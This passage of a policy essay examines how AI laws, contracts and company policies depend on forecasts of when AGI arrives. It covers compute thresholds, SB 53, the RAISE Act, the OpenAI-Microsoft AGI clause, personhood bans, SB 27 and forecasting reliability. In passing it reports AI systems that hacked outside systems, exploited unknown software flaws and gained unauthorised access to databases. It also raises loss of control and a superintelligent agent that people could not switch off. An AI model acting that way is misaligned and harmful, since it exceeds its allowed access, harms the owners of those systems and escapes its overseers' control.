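The disclosure doesn't exempt Anthropic from SB 53, because training a single model above the compute threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new frontier model, so Anthropic wouldn't have to publish one for a Claude model below the threshold, even if it was among the best in the world. A company whose models were all below the threshold would have no duties under the law, however capable they were. This was deliberate, as a California Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion of models below the threshold among the bill's amendments.

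The gap will widen if algorithms keep improving. Suppose a certain level of ability took 10^26 calculations when SB 53 became law. The table shows how many it would take later under two of Epoch AI's estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Time since SB 53 became law | Compute needed halves every eight months | Efficiency rises sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
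| Two years | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Three years | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A model with that ability would fall below even the EU's lower threshold after about 15 months at the faster rate and after 27 months at the slower one.

As budgets grow, more ordinary models exceed the EU threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold. Raising it would spare developers of unremarkable models, but would also exempt more of the capable models that need little compute.

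A compute threshold is therefore more a forecast of how AI will improve than of when. The rule will cover AGI that arrives early because companies build enormous models, but it may miss AGI that arrives early because of better algorithms. If AGI comes late or never, regulators will spend their time on a growing number of models that are no longer exceptional.

The EU can correct its threshold more easily than California can. The European Commission can change the number by a decision that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. California's threshold alone determines whether a model is covered, but the Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as test results and the number of users. A developer whose model is above the EU threshold can argue that it poses no such risk.

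California's legislators must vote on any change to SB 53's definitions. An earlier draft would have let the state's Attorney General revise them directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final law requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, with more due every year, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Public comments closed on 1 June 2026, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. A bill based on the first report and passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, 19 months after comments closed. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the compute needed for the same ability would fall about 17-fold over those 19 months.

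*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which argued for using compute, already advised regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures. One candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better pretraining algorithms lower the loss, so a loss limit would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. However, Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Epoch AI similarly criticizes how regulators count compute.

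### Duties that depend on revenue and incidents

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, describes these laws and California's SB 53 as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage serious risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

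Lawmakers need less foresight to write these rules than to set a compute threshold, because a company's revenue is on record and an incident has already happened. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use in later laws.

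A revenue test assumes that dangerous AI will come from companies with large revenues. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors could keep its models for its own research, and it might build a superintelligence without ever reaching $500 million in revenue. Revenue tests also don't replace compute thresholds, which California and New York still use to decide which models count as frontier models.

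Incident rules depend on a guess about what the first serious failures will be. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a frontier model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply when OpenAI's AI carried out a hack. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this omission a mistake. The drafters had prepared for casualties, but the early incidents were hacks, and Singer and colleagues mention models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

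Reporting deadlines also assume a certain pace of progress. In Davidson and Houlden's fastest scenarios, AI makes more than ten years of progress in one year. A 15-day deadline would then be equivalent to at least five months at the recent pace, and a 72-hour deadline to a month. A company would make a decade of progress between yearly audits. Illinois's first compulsory audits are due in 2028, while Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

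If advanced AI comes late or never, these laws will have given large companies some extra paperwork and the public useful information about ordinary failures. If it comes early, the reporting channels will at least exist, but a company can file a report and still continue. Singer and colleagues think California will still have to respond separately to AI that fully automates AI research.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that catastrophe was imminent. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. Officials would have to prove a prediction before they could act under the draft, and they might have little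 time to collect evidence if a dangerous ability appeared suddenly.

### Contracts and company policies triggered by a stage

Some agreements change their terms when AI reaches a named stage, whenever that happens. The best known is OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor. Under the original terms, Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI's definition of AGI does not specify how to measure "most economically valuable work", so OpenAI, which would gain from declaring AGI, also had the most control over what the term meant. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed on a financial test, which OpenAI would meet once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits.

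OpenAI and Microsoft have since made less of their contract depend on AGI. In October 2025 they agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, even if AGI came first, but OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a total cap.

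| Version of the contract | If AGI arrives in 2028 | If AGI never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Microsoft has no licence to the new system | Microsoft's licence runs its full term |
| October 2025 | OpenAI stops sharing revenue once the panel agrees; Microsoft's licence to models continues until 2032 | No AGI verdict ends the revenue sharing |
| April 2026 | OpenAI keeps paying until 2030 or the cap | OpenAI keeps paying until 2030 or the cap |

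Two of the best-informed companies in the industry first used a stage of AI development as the trigger, then added someone to decide whether it had been reached, and finally chose a date for the payments. A fixed date is easier to budget for and avoids arguments about whether AGI exists, so choosing one doesn't show that the companies think AGI is far away.

In February 2024 Elon Musk sued OpenAI in California and asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. His complaint cited a paper in which Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of AGI. Musk withdrew the suit that June, before the court had ruled on the question, and later sued in federal court. The claims that reached trial in 2026 concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose and whether others had profited unfairly from it. The court could decide those claims without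 deciding whether AGI existed.

The episode shows how such a contract can go wrong. If a system meets some definitions of AGI and fails others, each side can find experts to support it. Parties to a new contract could reduce the risk by naming a test, a person to run it, and a date on which the clause expires if nobody has run the test. Without that date, a clause that depends on AGI being achieved might bind them for decades.

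Companies' own safety policies also use stages as triggers. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress covers both expected and observed speed-ups, and in November 2026 the company cited an expected one. A trigger that includes expectations can take effect before the danger arises. If the forecast proves too early, the company will have adopted some safeguards sooner than necessary. The rule still applies if the company underestimates the speed-up and only later observes it, but there will be less time left to prepare.

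Outsiders can at least partly check an observed speed-up, as METR did at Anthropic, but an expectation is much harder to check because a company can change its mind about its own future models without any outside event. The policy therefore works best when the company has no strong reason to prefer a particular answer, and a company preparing to sell shares usually has one.

SB 53 gives such policies some legal force. According to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, large frontier developers must write, publish and implement their frameworks, and they face civil penalties for violations. A company that ignored a trigger in its own framework could therefore face a penalty. But it may revise the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so it could weaken a trigger before reaching it.

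### Rules written before a stage arrives

Several American states have decided in advance that AI will not be a legal person, meaning something that can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Idaho passed such a law in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Both laws also cover animals and parts of the natural environment, so they were not written mainly with superintelligence in mind. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and declare AI systems nonsentient.

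Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a study of legal personality, argues that most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and none should at present. The usual practical argument for legal personality is that it would give victims someone to sue. Chesterman replies that if a driverless car were legally responsible for a crash, its manufacturer could tell the victim to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. Businesses don't need AI to be a legal person either, because American law already recognises contracts that software agents make for people.

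The other argument is moral and depends more on forecasts. Courts and legislatures once denied full legal status to slaves and married women, and they changed the law as views about who deserved that status changed. Chesterman thinks that no current AI has a comparable claim, but that superintelligence may eventually make it necessary to reconsider. The state bans will do no harm if AI never develops anything that matters morally, but if it does, judges in those states will have to wait for legislators to act, perhaps long after the evidence has changed.

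Banning AI personhood also does little to control what AI does. The legal scholar Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents already act in ways that comply with or break the law, whatever their legal status. SB 53 and the RAISE Act reflect this by covering AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, without treating the AI as a criminal. A ban also does not stop people from letting an AI make the decisions of an ordinary company, which is already a legal person.

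Other legislators want to prevent the most advanced AI from being built, or at least delay it. A law against superintelligence has to identify it before it exists. If the law defines superintelligence by what it can do, officials may not learn that a company has broken the law until the system is running. If it limits computing power instead, it has the same weakness as other compute thresholds.

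California legislators introduced both stricter and milder AI bills in early December 2026. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes SB 11 as an outright moratorium. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would instead slow research. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to frontier AI research. A company would also have to wait before using a new model for that research, though it could sell the model to customers immediately. These restrictions resemble policies that the AI Futures Project had simulated, and its forecasters advised one of SB 27's sponsors.

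SB 27 applies to companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 calculations. It would cover a well-funded laboratory with no customers, and models too efficient to reach SB 53's threshold. It could still exclude a small company that made a major discovery cheaply.

The case for SB 27 depends on short timelines. Mowshowitz writes that he would not have supported such a bill a year earlier, because he would have worried about clumsy or excessive enforcement, but he supports it now because he thinks AI that improves itself could be less than a year away. The bill's limits would begin on 1 April 2027. If AI automates its own research before then, the limits will come too late to delay that stage, though they could still slow what follows. If that stage is decades away, the limits will have slowed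 useful research in California for little benefit unless officials loosen them, as the bill would allow. A permanent moratorium could not be adjusted in this way, and if superintelligence is impossible, it would forbid only attempts to build it.

The federal government has adopted "superintelligence", the name of a future stage of AI, for present technology. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, covers all AI. It requires agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" but leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Some agencies were still using "AI" in December, according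 to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

For now the order changes vocabulary more than anyone's rights or duties. But a federal document may now use "super intelligence" for an ordinary chatbot, so agencies will need another term if a machine ever surpasses the best human minds. A contract may use the word to mean exactly that kind of machine. If a clause ends a licence "when superintelligence exists", the parties could face an expensive dispute about whether that happened years ago.

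The existing federal definition of AI, from a 2020 law, assumes that people set the system's goals. It describes AI as a machine-based system that works towards "human-defined objectives". This fits today's agents, which start from a person's request, but a lawyer could argue that it excludes a self-sufficient AI that chose its own goals. The EU's definition avoids this problem by covering "explicit or implicit objectives" without specifying who sets them. Whoever writes the new American definition could do the same without having to predict when such an AI will exist.

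## How much weight legal decisions should give to long-run forecasts

Some serious people expect AGI within two years, and others expect it after 2050. Legislators who wait to learn who is right are also making a decision, because existing law applies in the meantime. Researchers disagree about whether legislators should consider the forecast probabilities at all, and about how far a government may restrict people because of them.

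### The case against relying on probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI have no sound basis. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but no past events closely resemble the arrival of superintelligent AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from physics and thousands of smaller impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

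A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know an event's true probability, but one of them is cautious and never gives an estimate below 1%. The cautious forecaster would give a one-in-a-million catastrophe a 1% chance, which is ten thousand times too high. Yet if the two answered separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a trillion questions to show reliably who was better using the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. This is partly because luck would differ between the two sets. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, including about 800 on events with a true probability below 1%. That is still far more questions than anyone will be able to score on AI catastrophes.

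Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. A government has to justify limiting people's freedom, and they don't think it can do so with a numerical forecast that reasonable people may reject. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from whatever happens. Examples include early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government.

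In a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that a measure should be harder to justify if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The point about burdening the wrong person applies well to a company whose model helps a criminal, but less well when a company's own AI breaks into other people's systems, as OpenAI's has done.

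One reader of the 2024 essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI is unnecessary and would make the risk worse. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is a reasonable rule for protecting freedom. But a burden of proof only determines who loses when the evidence is poor, and doesn't reduce the danger.

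Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build up a record on those, and object mainly to poor definitions. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because AI could meet the question's definition by doing well in graduate exams. A legislator could accept everything they say about extinction and still use a well-defined forecast of AI's capabilities. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, says their argument also doesn't extend to laws about present harms such as deepfakes.

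### The case against waiting for proof

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that major laws usually take years to write and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. This makes the "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and acting too late worse for AI than for slower technologies. If a law takes three years from first draft to enforcement, and AI's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, that horizon will be 512 times as long when enforcement begins. Legislators who wait for proof of a danger before they start drafting will end up with a law written for the AI of three years earlier.

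California's governor asked a group of researchers for advice on this problem. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) answered that evidence for a policy can include predictions as well as observed harms. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. The example lends less support to AI forecasts, because the nuclear prediction rests on well-tested physics and Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI forecasts lack a comparable basis.

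Their historical evidence is more useful. Early decisions about the internet's design persisted even after risks emerged, so building in safety early can avoid expensive changes later. But mistakes in early laws can persist too. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favour rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure, outside testing and reports of harm, along with ways to change a threshold when it stops working. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for governments to set up reporting that generates evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor support such measures too, so the remaining dispute is about restrictions.

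Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose a strategy that uses this common ground. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well later by recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and creating flexible legal powers. This preparation takes years, so they would start before anyone knows whether AI will transform society. They distrust detailed rules for future technology. In 1992, for example, the United States passed a law on home audio taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

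Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on this preparation. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, they write, the 5% chance of success would justify its cost a thousand times over. For that to be true, success would have to be worth 20,000 times the cost. The same reasoning would justify nearly any project with a small chance of affecting something enormous. But they limit the proposal to measures that hardly slow innovation, so a mistake would mostly waste public money. That is a good reason to spend generously, though the money and experts could also go towards other dangers.

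### Preparing the law for superintelligent agents

Kolt thinks lawmakers should consider superintelligent agents now, and his argument doesn't depend on when they will arrive. Some of the changes he describes have already begun. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written. If AI agents later draft laws, decide cases and enforce the results, and most of them run on the same few models, one model's bias could affect every stage. Agents might also change rules faster than people can learn them.

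Kolt also asks why a superintelligent agent would obey the law. Threats of punishment may not deter a machine whose motives are unlike a person's, and people might be unable to switch it off. He prefers agents that treat obeying the law as a duty, but calls it an open question whether researchers can build them.

Lawmakers who write rules for agents nobody has seen may guess wrong, as American legislators did about home taping. But Kolt mainly asks for research and for scrutiny of AI's growing role in legal institutions. Both are useful even if superintelligence never arrives.

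Chesterman opposes making AI a legal person today. To make sure victims can recover damages, he would instead require companies to keep their code traceable, supervise their systems strictly and have money available for claims. He also suggests that if superintelligence reopened the question of legal status, people might no longer be the ones deciding it. Granting AI legal status early would not prevent that, and it would be hard to undo, whereas a later legislature can easily reverse a refusal. Waiting therefore seems right on almost any forecast.

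### What courts require of a prediction

American federal courts judge expert predictions under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side that calls the expert must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong and how widely the field accepts it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that judges may exclude an opinion if only the expert's own word connects it to the data.

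Some AI evidence would do fairly well under these rules. METR has published how it measures time horizons, outsiders have reanalysed its data, and its estimates come with error ranges. An expert could probably testify that the horizon has recently doubled about every four months. To add that AI will replace programmers by 2029, the expert would have to establish what horizon is enough to replace a programmer. Even forecasters who use the trend have to guess this, so a judge could exclude the conclusion under *Joiner*.

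Long-run dates would hold up less well in court, because an opposing lawyer could point to the 69-year gap in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, or to the AI Futures Project's manual adjustments and frequent revisions. Unless the court ordered Anthropic to disclose the redacted evidence behind METR's judgement that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, opposing lawyers could not properly question an expert about that judgement.

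A forecast that fails the Rule 702 test can still have value. The rule is meant to keep unreliable expert testimony out of trials, and it doesn't stop a legislature from using the best guess available.

People who sue in federal court over a future harm must also have standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the government would intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. It required a "certainly impending" injury and refused to rely on a chain of guesses about what officials would do. In some cases, the Court has accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead.

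A person who sued to stop a company from building superintelligence would also have to rely on a chain of guesses. The company would have to succeed and then lose control of the system, the system would have to injure the plaintiff, and a court order would have to be able to prevent this. If each step had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, all four together would have a 24% chance. A judge might also doubt that a danger to all humanity is particular enough to one plaintiff.

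The Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue over a long-range danger in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), where the state challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The state owned coastal land, the sea had already risen, and scientists expected it to rise further. The Court also gave weight to Massachusetts's position as a state. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a lawsuit by a hospital that an AI agent has already hacked and that has good reason to expect another attack, and the hospital wouldn't need a forecast of AGI to bring it.

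### Precaution and the climate cases

Governments can often act on weaker evidence than a trial requires. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. European judges applied this principle in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), when they upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists had not proved that its use there made human infections harder to treat. But they said that a purely hypothetical risk would not justify a ban.

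AI-run hacking would easily pass that test because it has already happened. A takeover by superintelligent AI is a harder case, because the evidence consists of theoretical arguments, experiments on current models and disputed forecasts. Judges could reasonably disagree about whether that is more than a hypothesis. Winter and Bullock reject the extreme version of the precautionary principle, which would ban any technology that its makers can't prove safe, because a ban can do more harm than it prevents. They find the European Union's version more reasonable because it requires weighing the harms of acting against those of not acting.

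Climate rulings show that courts sometimes rely on projections covering decades. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of a climate law because it left too much of the emissions reduction until after 2030.

AI forecasts are a much weaker basis for such orders. Climate models rest on tested physics and have a good record. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 past projections of global temperature and found that 14 matched what happened, after correcting for actual emissions and other outside influences. Judges can estimate a country's share of the problem because a tonne of carbon dioxide has about the same effect wherever it comes from, but nobody can estimate how much one AI model adds to the chance of a catastrophe. Governments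 had also endorsed the main scientific findings and accepted climate goals before the courts held them to account.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay pointed out that climate scientists can compare a policy with a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but AI forecasters have no such baseline. Companies need to make their AI products controllable in order to sell them, so nobody can say what the risk would be without any safety work.

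Climate scientists publish separate projections for different paths of emissions, because future warming depends on what people decide to do. AI forecasters could likewise give one date if people slow development and another if they don't, which would be more useful to lawmakers than a single date.

### When a rule is worth its cost

In the simplest calculation, a rule is worth having if its cost is less than the loss it would avoid multiplied by the probability of that loss. If the loss is 20 units and either of two rules would prevent all of it, a reporting duty that costs 1 unit is worthwhile when the loss is more than 5% likely, while a ban that costs 15 units is worthwhile only when the loss is more than 75% likely.

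A ban is easier to justify if legislators can lift it. Suppose a ban costs 1.5 units a year for ten years, and that after two years good evidence will show whether the danger is real. If it is, legislators keep the ban, which prevents 20 units of harm at a total cost of 15, for a gain of 5. If it isn't, they lift the ban after spending 3. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected gain is 5p − 3(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 37.5%. If legislators couldn't lift the ban early, p would have to be above 75%.

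Anna and Ben, the two invented forecasters, both have a median of 2040 for AGI, but Anna gives it a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and Ben gives it 42%. Suppose the loss occurs if AGI arrives by then and no rule is in place.

| Measure | Probability needed | On Anna's forecast (25%) | On Ben's forecast (42%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 5% | Worth its cost | Worth its cost |
| Ban that legislators can lift after two years | 37.5% | Not worth its cost | Worth its cost |
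| Ban for the full ten years | 75% | Not worth its cost | Not worth its cost |

A legislator can adopt the reporting duty and reject the ten-year ban without deciding which forecaster to believe, but the choice about the shorter ban depends on which one they believe.

Other assumptions can matter more than the date. A report doesn't prevent anything unless someone acts on it. If the reporting duty avoided only a quarter of the loss, its threshold would be 20%, and both forecasts would still justify it. The threshold would rise to 50% if the duty avoided only a tenth, and then neither forecast would be high enough. Supporters of a reporting law may therefore do better to show that officials will use the reports than to argue about when AGI will arrive. Similarly, if AGI caused the loss only half the time, Anna's figure would fall to 12.5% and Ben's to 21%, and neither would justify the shorter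 ban.

Legislators may also fail to lift a ban when they should. Winter and Bullock warn that regulations are harder to change than people expect. If legislators had only an even chance of lifting an unnecessary ban, the threshold for the shorter ban would rise from 37.5% to 64%, and Ben would reject it. An expiry date helps because the ban ends unless legislators vote to keep it. But if the feared loss is permanent, later action can't undo a loss that occurs while legislators wait for better evidence.

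The calculation doesn't work when nobody can put a value on the loss. Using the experts' median forecast in the tournament, a measure that removed all risk of extinction would be worthwhile if extinction were more than 33 times as bad as the measure's cost. Using the superforecasters' median, the threshold is 263 times. People who count every life that might ever exist would put the loss far above either figure, so almost any measure would be worthwhile, however low the probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Winter and Bullock add that the benefits of AI could be just as large, since it might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. With immense values on both sides, the calculation gives no clear answer.

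It also leaves out who bears the burden and whether the government has the right to impose it, and it assumes that the rule reduces the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think that confining powerful AI to a few companies could make catastrophes more likely, because many services would then share the same weaknesses. If they are right, even certainty that AGI is coming would not justify that policy.

### How the answer depends on who decides

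Judges mostly rule on past events, which usually doesn't require predicting when AGI will arrive. Compensation for future earnings is an exception. Suppose an accident at the end of 2026 leaves a 30-year-old programmer unable to work, and she would otherwise have worked until the end of 2060. If her job would have ended on the day AGI arrived, Anna's probabilities imply about 16 more years of pay and Ben's about 18, instead of 34. Either forecast would cut her compensation roughly in half. But it is far from certain that AGI would end her job at once, and she usually couldn't ask for more money if AGI came later than forecast. A judge should give such a forecast little weight and rely on current evidence about programmers' pay and employment. Where the law allows, yearly payments that a court can later adjust would be better than a single sum.

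Regulators can give forecasts more weight if the legislature has told them to prevent future harm. The US Clean Air Act, for example, covers pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court said that the EPA could refuse to act because of scientific uncertainty only if the uncertainty was too great for the agency to make a reasoned judgement.

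In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, the Court required regulators to show a significant risk before tightening a limit. The leading opinion suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly wouldn't be significant, but that one in a thousand might be. Both median estimates of extinction from AI are above one in a thousand, but regulators have no data on extinction comparable to studies of workers exposed to benzene. They could more easily justify rules based on forecasts of particular abilities, such as hacking. They can also update their rules more easily than legislators can, which helps when forecasts change several times a year.

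Legislatures may act on predictions that nobody can prove, and voters can remove them if they judge badly. This partly answers the objection about legitimacy, although a majority can still restrict a minority unfairly. Because laws take years to pass and tend to last, legislators should avoid writing a particular AGI date into them. Forecasts are more useful for deciding how soon to hire experts, give regulators powers and schedule the next review.

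Treaty negotiators have the hardest task, because they need agreement from governments that believe different forecasts and have different interests. Bengio and colleagues note that international coordination can take a long time and limits each country's freedom to experiment. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and inspection, even though inspectors could focus on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Inspectors could similarly focus on advanced chips, which very few factories make, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI capability.

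Treaties take so long that negotiators have to begin while the evidence is still too weak to justify a ban, but they don't have to agree on a date for AGI first. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, requires regular scientific reviews and lets its members tighten limits without negotiating a new treaty. Governments could agree now to measure and inspect advanced AI, and to set limits that take effect only when AI passes an agreed test.
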